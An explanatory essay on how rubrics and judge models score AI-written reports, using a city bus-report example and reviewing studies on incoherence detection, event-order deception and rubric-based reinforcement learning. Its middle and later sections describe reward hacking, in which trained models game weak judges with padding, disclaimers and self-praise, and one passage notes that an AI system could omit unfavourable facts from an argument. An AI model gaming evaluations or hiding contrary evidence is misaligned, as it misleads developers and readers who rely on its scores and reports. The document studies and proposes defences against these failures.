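The council's rubric has no criterion for whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, so a report can earn every point and still give bad advice. Suppose a third bus report, C, recommends replacing all 40 diesel buses with electric ones at the correct cost of $38 million, compares them with hybrids at $26 million, and meets the other three criteria. It would earn all 20 points even if it also stated that the city has $30 million to spend and that electric buses can't finish the longest routes on one charge, both of which count against its recommendation.

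Checking the claims in report C one at a time doesn't reveal its problem, because every figure matches the city's records. The problem is in how the figures relate to the recommendation.

A judge has to compare at least two parts of a document to notice other faults of this kind. A report could misplace its emphasis, with three pages on air quality and half a sentence on the routes that electric buses can't finish. Its section on costs could be based on buses charging overnight, while its section on timetables has them running all night. Or it could describe events in an order that suggests the wrong cause.

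### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that lists of criteria cannot fully capture an expert's judgement of university work that has no single correct answer, such as essays, field reports and design projects. Sadler distinguishes "quality", which belongs to a work as a whole, from "a quality", which is one of its properties. The central claim is that marking each property and combining the marks would give many works a different grade from a careful overall judgement, even if no marker made a mistake.

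One reason is that any list of criteria is a sample. Published marking schemes for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such schemes. Some works will therefore have an important strength or fault that isn't on the list. Markers may also recognise a quality that they can't put into words, which Sadler connects with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because a marker who can't name what is wrong with an essay may have noticed a real fault or may simply dislike the essay.

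Criteria also interact. In report C, the cost is correct and the recommendation is clear, but the two conflict because the budget is $30 million. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a weighted sum accounts for none of them. Most of those combinations don't matter for a bus report, but the council has to work out which ones do before it has read the report.

Sadler proposes a strict two-part test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that falls short of excellence on any criterion, or a mediocre work that is strong on all of them. The council's rubric fails the second part because of report C. It would probably fail the first part too, since an excellent report might show in two sentences that no manufacturer can deliver hybrids and then sensibly drop the comparison.

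According to Sadler, human markers form an overall view while they read, and when the total disagrees with it, they often adjust the marks on the criteria until the two match. Many are reluctant to admit this to students or colleagues. Adjusting the marks undermines the purpose of scoring criteria separately, but it protects good work from a bad formula. A judge model that assesses each criterion in its own call can't make this adjustment because no call produces an overall view, so Report C would keep its 20 points.

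Sadler also describes teachers who discover a decisive fault that isn't on the list they gave their students. They can't count it against a student without breaking what amounts to a contract. The council has made no such promise to an AI system, so it can reject report C for a reason it never wrote down. A developer ranking several systems has less freedom, because the comparison is fair only if the same rules apply to all of them.

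### How good is the evidence for his claim?

The evidence against rubrics is thin. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 27 publications and concluded that, with few exceptions, the empirical support for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Some critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. *Revitalising rubrics* (Campbell and Bokhove) reports that the claims that no list of criteria is complete and that some criteria cannot be described rest mostly on Sadler's article, which offers mainly anecdotal evidence.

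That complaint is fair about frequency, since Sadler developed the observations in conversations with academics and counted nothing. But one document like report C is enough to show that a particular list is incomplete. We still need data on how often such documents turn up and on whether people who judge the whole notice the faults that a list leaves out.

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) describes a science department at the University of Nottingham whose markers gave each of 3,436 exam essays an overall mark and a level on each of seven criteria. Three lecturers had written down beforehand how much they thought each criterion should count. The researchers used random forests, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how much each criterion contributed to predicting the overall marks.

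| Group of criteria | Expected weight, year 2 | Estimated weight, year 2 | Expected weight, year 3 | Estimated weight, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking, including the argument | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge, including use of the literature | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

The lecturers expected critical thinking to count most, and to count for more in the final year. In both years, however, the overall marks depended more on descriptions of concepts and the range of literature. Development of the argument, the criterion closest to measuring whether a conclusion follows, counted for less than the lecturers had intended. The estimates are rough because some criteria correlated above .7, which makes their contributions hard to separate, and because three lecturers may not represent all the markers. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption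 that a holistic mark automatically reflects how well a work holds together. The department later replaced holistic marking with a fully analytic method.

Sadler lists known problems with traditional holistic marking, including fatigue, bias, halo effects and the influence of one essay on the mark given to the next. He also accepts that the weakness of preset criteria is not enough to justify holistic marking.

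### Can one more criterion cover the whole?

The obvious reply to Sadler is to add the missing criterion. The council could require that "the recommendation is consistent with the report's own figures on cost, budget and routes", and report C would fail it. Adding a criterion works for faults that somebody has thought of, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence is an easy fault to think of.

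*ReportLogic* (2026) takes this approach to AI-written research reports, breaking logical quality into specific items for a judge to check in each report. Some items cover whether the report stays on topic and gives each section a clear role in one line of analysis. Others draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a warrant is the reason a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. For these, the judge checks whether key claims have relevant evidence and whether the report makes its warrants explicit.

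The council's new criterion, however, is a small holistic judgement rather than an atomic unit. To apply it, a judge has to find the recommendation, the cost, the budget and the facts about the routes, which may be pages apart, and decide whether they fit together. Such judgements are less dependable than checks on content. In the study of financial reports described earlier, two judge models agreed well on specific checkpoints but poorly on general rules about flawed arguments. The council's wording should be more dependable than a general rule because it names the figures to compare.

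If the new criterion is worth five points, report C still scores 20 out of 25, or 80%, despite its contradiction. The council would need a gate, meaning a rule that a report with such a contradiction fails whatever its total score.

Some judge models are poor at recognising incoherence even when asked about it directly. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. The two stories in a pair were almost identical, but in one of them a later event contradicted something earlier. In the title example, Mary is a vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. The models rated the coherence of each story from 1 to 7. The best model rated the coherent versions 1.66 points higher on average, and for four of the six the gap was less than one point. Asking for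 a true-or-false answer didn't help.

The contradictions left some trace in the models' internal activity. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's activity at the contradictory sentence, it could tell the two versions apart about 80% of the time. By the end of the story, its accuracy was usually much lower. This is worrying for long reports, because the judge typically gives its verdict after reading everything. But the models were small or are now old, and a two-paragraph story is very different from an eight-page report.

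A newer model did better on a different kind of test. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) damaged the coherence of passages in nine ways and had Qwen3.5-27B rate them under two sets of instructions. With both sets, the ratings revealed all nine kinds of damage at the highest severity. The researchers combined the ratings of many passages, so small differences could add up. This helps a developer comparing two systems, but it may not help the council, which has only one report with a contradiction that may take up a single sentence.

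### True statements in a misleading order

A document can also mislead through the order of its statements. Suppose the council cut evening buses, then passenger numbers fell, and then the council raised fares. A report could say that passenger numbers fell, and that the council then cut evening buses and later raised fares. All three events happened, but this order makes the cuts look like a response to falling demand when they may have caused it.

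Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from accounts that keep a story's events but change their order. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, averaging about 260 words. For each one, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in chronological order, and software shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new account by adding one event at a time, under instructions to present each as happening after everything already in the text. Two annotators checked 200 of the new accounts and found that nearly all changed the meaning of the original while leaving its individual events intact.

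The researchers controlled each account's shuffle degree, which is the share of event pairs that have swapped places relative to the true order. The bus story has three events and so three pairs, one of which is swapped, giving a shuffle degree of 1/3, or .33. At the easy level the degree was .80 to .90, close to a complete reversal. At the hardest level it was .05 to .15, with only a few events out of place.

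They then tested how well different methods could tell the correct summaries from the rearranged ones, given the original book or transcript. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rearranged one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 50%, and a perfect method reaches 100%.

| Method | What it scores | Easy level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
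|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Facts and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, since it checks each fact separately and the facts in a rearranged account are true. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole text and rated its consistency with the source. But at 64%, it still failed to give the correct summary the higher score in at least a third of comparisons. Reading the whole text allowed it to compare the order of events with the order in the source, but didn't ensure that it did.

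DoveScore, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, makes that comparison a separate step:

1. A model splits the text into event facts, such as "the council raised fares", and descriptive facts whose order doesn't matter, such as "the city has 40 buses".
2. It checks each fact against the source.
3. It puts the correct events into the order given in the source, then into the order given in the text. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

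The final score is

α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

where *E* is the share of event facts that are correct, *O* is the order score, *D* is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. Take the rearranged bus story and add the fact that the city has 40 buses. All four facts are correct, so *E* and *D* are both 1. The order score is .67 and α is .75, which gives .75 × .67 + .25, or .75. FActScore would give the same text full marks.

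DoveScore beat the best of the older fact-by-fact methods by almost nine points but the best whole-text judge by only one point. At the hardest level, it did slightly worse than that judge. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs improvement. The method also checks only one relation between facts, the order of events. It would give report C a high score because the report's events are in the right order and its faulty recommendation is not an event.

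All of the judges in this test were small models from 2025 or earlier. Whole-text judging scored 50.9% with the smallest Qwen-3 model and 63.5% with the largest, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably beat every score in the table. A stronger model would help FActScore much less, because the method discards the order of the text before it starts checking. The test texts are also stories, where most of the meaning depends on sequence. A report on buses depends less on sequence, except in passages that explain why something happened.

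### Judging an argument one step at a time

When a document is split into parts for scoring, a judge can still check each link between them as a separate step. William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, tried this with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They wanted to know whether people who each see only a fragment of an argument can together decide if its conclusion is true.

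For each argument, an Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that could be called true or false with at least 90% confidence. The same person then supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second employee added quotations meant to undermine each step. This produced a small tree with the main claim at the top, much like the trees some rubrics use.

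The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their estimates. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed.

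Participants who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 correctly. With the full trees, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims (42%) and 1 of 25 false ones. So 91% of the claims it accepted were true, but it missed most of the true ones.

These figures are flattering because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, looking for settings that let few false claims through. With a more ordinary setting, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Adding subclaims also did not clearly improve on showing judges the main claim with a few quotations.

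The steps were good at exposing weak parts of a claim. With the ordinary way of combining estimates, nine of the false claims had at least one step that judges considered less than 25% likely, compared with one of the true claims. But in eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no supporting evidence.

One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, which none of the subclaims mentioned. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, and together they made the claim sound convincing. The person writing the rebuttal could only offer quotations, which are a poor way to show that something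 is missing.

Missing context was another problem. One review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", and judges who saw only these words could reasonably conclude that the activists were in high school. Elsewhere the review makes clear that they are older, for instance by mentioning that one is a college graduate. The method also rejected 12 true claims, and for half of them the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a paragraph can make it clear that a reviewer likes a film even if no single sentence proves it.

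A judge would probably catch the contradiction in report C if shown the recommendation, the cost and the budget together, but would miss it if shown the air quality figures instead of the budget. Whoever builds the tree decides which facts the judges see together, and an AI system arguing for its own recommendation would have a reason to leave out the budget.

The experiment can't measure how much was lost by splitting the task, since no comparable group of judges read the whole review. Ought's staff also chose claims that would suit small trees, and some participants judged more than one step of the same tree. The reviews were about a page long. An argument that runs through an eight-page report would need a much larger tree, and each extra step is another chance for a judge to mistakenly reject a true conclusion.

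### Sound steps in a rejected paper

In a recent test, AI systems did most steps of a research project well but still produced poor papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, which work on a task with little supervision, the central questions of two unpublished papers, one each. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage to produce its own paper. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce every result. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

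Both reviewers liked the literature reviews but rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude, after trying a few signals without success, that no such signal could work. Nearly everything the agent did before drawing that conclusion would have passed a checklist of research steps.

A rubric of broad qualities would have done better than a list of steps, because the reviewers' scores for separate qualities were low too. They gave 1 or 2 out of 4 for quality, clarity and significance, and the only 3 was for one paper's originality. The case is therefore evidence against judging a paper by the stages of work behind it, but little evidence against scoring its qualities separately. It also covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

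The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked examples that the experts considered among the most damaging, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as about equally serious and responded to fundamental objections by adding caveats. In the bus case, a similar review would list "the recommended buses cost $8 million more than the city has" between a missing page number and a misspelled street name.

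## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric?

A rubric that can't catch report C does limited harm if the council uses it once, because few reports happen to fail in exactly that way. Training a model on the same rubric is riskier, because training favours any report that scores well, even for the wrong reason.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge model applies the rubric to each. The weighted sum of the verdicts becomes the answer's reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like those that scored above the group's average more likely and answers like the others less likely. Suppose the judge wrongly passes any bus report with "air quality" in a heading. In a one-off evaluation, this mistake helps only the reports that happen to have such a heading, but in training the model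 is rewarded each time it adds one, so nearly all its reports may soon have the heading, with or without any analysis under it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

Cost makes the problem worse. In the main study below, training a model on medical questions took about a million answers, and the judge had to grade every one. Developers therefore often train with cheap judges, which tend to make more mistakes.

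### When the judge is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures of the judge from failures of the rubric. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test questions per field. The panel played no part in training, so the model could not learn its weaknesses.

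Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (points for newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (points for all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training judge starts crediting the model's bus report for ridership, hybrids and air quality, worth three, two and two points. If all three panel judges reject the ridership verdict and accept the others, the rate is 3/7, or 43%. The measure is conservative because a verdict counts toward the numerator only if all three panel judges reject it.

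| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two-thirds of the rubric items for which the model was newly getting credit were ones that every panel member judged unmet. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's score rose from .25 to .38 and then slipped to .36. On HealthBench, an outside test, the model trained with the weak judge improved from .214 to .293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached .316 and kept nearly all its gain. In repeats of the weak-judge medical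 run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The researchers had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The council's "ridership data cited" asks for passenger numbers and their source, and a judge might pass a report that gives only the numbers.
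- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** A judge might pass a report on "clear recommendation" because it sounds keen on electric buses, though it never recommends them.
- **Matching too loosely (29%).** A judge might accept a paragraph on climate change as coverage of the city's air quality.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria, which already helps judges agree, should therefore also remove some of the weaknesses that a model can most easily exploit during training.

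Most developers can't afford to run the panel throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak judges, the training score didn't show when to stop.

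In the same test, the untrained model scored .75 with the panel on the medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt, and .25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above .38. This matters more to the council than to a developer, because if the council wants one report that covers its six points, it can include them in the request.

These runs show reward hacking under a judge with many faults at once. To isolate a single fault, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored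 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The model found the bonus soonest when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, at step 68 in one setting and step 478 in another. This is a concern for rubrics, because length and tidy headings often accompany good work. The researchers suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for the model to find by chance. A real judge's biases would probably take longer to exploit, because the bonus in these experiments was large and completely consistent.

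### When the rubric is incomplete

A perfect judge would still give report C full marks, because the fault is in the rubric. To look for this failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

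Without the rubric, the judges rated five qualities and the answer overall, each from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other measure fell. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge, more than twice as much as with the strong judge. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

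The likely explanation is what the criteria ask for. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false statement. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%), which a model can add to any medical answer.

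This imbalance is hard to avoid because the council can easily list what a bus report should contain, but it can't list every way a report might be padded, misleading or slightly wrong. All six of its criteria are presence criteria.

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or about 350 words to 950. For the same question, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria and to contain more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the presence score (r = −.008). So the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

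The result was similar but milder on the HealthBench questions. Overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges with and without a rubric disagreed less often. HealthBench's rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, which may partly explain the better agreement. The rubrics can't explain why quality fell less, because the model had never trained on them.

### How far to trust these results

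The evidence has several weaknesses. The main model is small, and the check with larger models covered only the judge's mistakes, not the incomplete rubric. The researchers trained once per setting, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. They acknowledge that the link between presence criteria and falling quality is only a correlation.

The reference judges are also AI models. When human experts marked about 3,200 verdicts in each field, the three panel members agreed with them at a macro F1 of .79 to .81. The strong training judge scored .80, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge's result is more reliable because that judge agreed with the experts less (.75 to .76) and the exploitation rate rose steeply during training.

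The judges without a rubric also had instructions. They were told to rate conciseness among other qualities, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions favour the untrained model, but they are reasonable for medical advice, and a judge model without them often rates longer text higher.

### Rewarding precision

If the missing penalties are the cause, adding them should help. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tests this by adding a second reward, for precision. Each unit of an answer earns credit only if it is factually correct and contributes something the rubric needs. A model trained on the ordinary rubric reward beat the untrained model in 10.6% of comparisons on one set of medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. With the precision reward added, the figures were 68.0% and 74.1%. The answers were also shorter and met about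 as many criteria as before. This is the best evidence that the one-sided reward causes much of the damage, because it comes from changing the reward directly.

A developer can also penalise length directly. In the training described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers longer than 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) lost up to half a point of reward. The penalty rarely applied in runs whose settings kept the model closer to its starting point, because those answers stayed short. It would not have applied to Mahmoud's 950-word answers either.

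Absence criteria also need to be scored appropriately. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates criteria into those that are required, those that can only add reward and those that can only subtract it, so a model gains nothing just for avoiding a fault. But every criterion in its instruction-following experiment was required, so the experiment doesn't show how much this separation helps.

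### Dropping criteria at random

A model can more easily exploit a criterion that is present at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of the criteria at each step and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for all 16 answers to a question, so their rewards stay comparable. The change takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

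They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, scored the models on benchmarks outside the training data. The largest model's scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
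| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the best score but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training at the peak, with or without dropout, so dropout is most useful to someone who doesn't know where the peak is.

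In science, the gains were largest on criteria that asked for comparisons, limitations and impact. With half the criteria dropped, the share of comparison criteria met rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, while criteria asking for examples gained about four points. Without dropout, science answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

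Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Otherwise, the model can still earn the reward. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the scores further in both fields and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 with no intervention.

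These are single runs, so the one-point and two-point differences in medicine could be due to chance. Most of the hacking also remained. With half the criteria dropped, the weaker judge still credited 37.2% of the medical criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 40.4% without dropout. Dropping criteria also can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

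Report C is the sort of document that shows what a rubric lacks, and a developer can have a model write such documents on purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this before training begins:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
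3. Another model revises the rubric so that it catches the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The cycle runs up to seven times, but stops early after several rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, and the repaired one also checks its location.

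The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was lower without deliberately flawed answers. It was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

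Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, usually by a small margin. They also led on every measure that corrects for length or formatting, which the researchers call "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. The researchers didn't track a stronger judge's score during training, as Mahmoud's team did, so they can't show how much hacking remained. A single model served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, and it can't repair a defect that it doesn't recognise. An attacker given the council's rubric might well produce report C, but the quality judge would still have to notice that the recommended buses cost more than the city has.

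### Changing the rubric during training

Someone who attacks a rubric before training can only guess what the model will learn to do. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead revise the rubrics while they train a model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports with citations. They first search the web for each question and have a model write criteria from the results. These criteria stay in force throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's new reports and the sources the model found, then adds criteria that reward useful points missing from the rubric and penalise bad habits. For example, a new criterion can penalise copying sources word for word to make citations look precise. To keep the rubric short, the software removes added criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that best separate the reports.

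Before this stage of training, the model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, it averaged 56.7 with criteria written from search results, 55.6 with criteria written from a model's own knowledge, and 54.8 with one general rubric. Revising the criteria during training raised the score by up to two more points, and the gap widened as training went on.

Once no report copies its sources, the filter may drop the criterion against copying because it no longer distinguishes between the reports. The model could then drift back to copying until GPT-4.1 detects it again. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn more generally that when criteria and model change in response to each other, each can move the other away from the intended goal.

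A later comparison suggests that changing the rubric matters less than the data and the original criteria. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model as DR Tulu on ordinary fixed rubrics. Their model averaged 58.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for DR Tulu. However, one benchmark came from the same collection as their training data, and on the other three the lead shrinks to about 1.3 points. DR Tulu also used their search tools instead of its own.

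Shao and colleagues found that the versions of their model with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks. They suspect that some versions had learned the preferences of the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The benchmarks also score reports with rubrics, so they may not show whether a reader without a rubric would prefer the result.

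## How can part scores and whole judgements be used together?

A developer can't tell from a rising rubric score whether readers like the reports better, so the developer has to ask readers who don't have the rubric. The council could also learn from these readers' overall judgements that its six criteria miss the fault in report C. But a reader who only says "this one is better" doesn't give the developer or the council much to act on, so some recent evaluations collect both part scores and overall judgements.

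### Items for one report, comparisons for two

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses some criteria to score single reports and others to compare two reports. A judge can decide whether a report covers what the task asked for by reading that report alone, but it is easier to judge the quality of its reasoning with a second report alongside. The benchmark has 40 research tasks, nine AI systems and 1,099 criteria, which human reviewers selected and revised from a model's drafts. A judge model scores a single report from 1 to 5 on 776 of these criteria. The other 323 are guidelines for comparing two reports, with five possible answers from clearly worse to clearly better.

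| Quality | Single-report items | Comparison guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the task asked | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis of the findings | 0 | 67 |
| Readability | 1 | 120 |

One task is to assess Japan's market for elderly consumers. A grader can use an item to check whether a report states the assumptions behind its spending estimate. A grader can also use a guideline to judge whether one report's spending scenarios are more useful to the reader than another report's analysis of different consumer groups.

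For most guidelines, the judge sees the relevant passages from both reports and a list of the differences between them. It compares the reports once in each order to limit the effect of position. A statistical model then converts the comparisons into a score from 0 to 100 for each report, which the researchers combine with the item scores.

To test the method, one reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems wrote them, and chose the better report in each pair or called a tie.

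| Method | Pairs on which it matched the reviewer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Items and comparisons together | 69 | 86.25% |
| Direct judgement of the full reports | 67 | 83.75% |
| Comparisons only | 66 | 82.5% |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 | 78.75% |
| Items only | 62 | 77.5% |
| Rubrics from the benchmarks that supplied the tasks | 51 | 63.75% |

The combined method agreed with the reviewer on only two more pairs than the direct judgement did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra work improved agreement. The extra work does provide an explanation of each choice. The comparisons-only version reused findings from the item scoring, so it didn't test comparison alone. The combined method also missed all seven of the reviewer's ties. Only one reviewer judged each pair, so it's unknown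 how often a second would have agreed with the first.

A separate experiment gives a better reason to compare reports side by side. Wu and colleagues had an AI system revise each of 40 reports into an improved, a worse and an equivalent version, and people confirmed the results. The combined method recognised 80% of the improvements and 47.5% of the deteriorations. When the researchers turned the comparison guidelines into items for scoring one report at a time, those figures fell to 15% and 35%. The gap was largest for readability, where the combined method got 21 of 25 judgements right and the item scoring got 6. The researchers used the same revisions to choose how large a score difference had to be to count as a change. This makes both methods look more accurate than they are, but it probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

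The part scores also show differences that the totals don't. ChatGPT's research system totalled 83.08 and LongCat's 82.62, but LongCat led by 7.8 points on reasoning and trailed by 5.7 on readability. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat, so an outside check of those scores would be useful.

### Learning a rubric from experts' choices

Experts can choose between two reports more quickly than they can write a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses their choices to train a model that writes rubrics. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, with three experts for each pair and the majority deciding. Training then worked as follows:

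1. The model reads a research question and writes several candidate rubrics with weighted items.
2. For each rubric, a judge model scores both reports on every item and calculates a weighted average for each report.
3. A rubric earns 1 point if the report the experts preferred scores higher, and loses 1 point if it doesn't.
4. The model loses a point for a badly formatted rubric, and another model's opinion of the rubric's quality also counts towards the reward.

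On questions not seen in training, the trained model's rubrics gave the higher score to the report experts preferred 65.68% of the time. General rubrics written by people did so 48.78% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5 reached 59.93% when it compared the two reports directly and 60.80% when it wrote its own rubrics. Most of the trained model's accuracy came from the experts' choices, since a model trained without the quality opinion still reached 64.81%.

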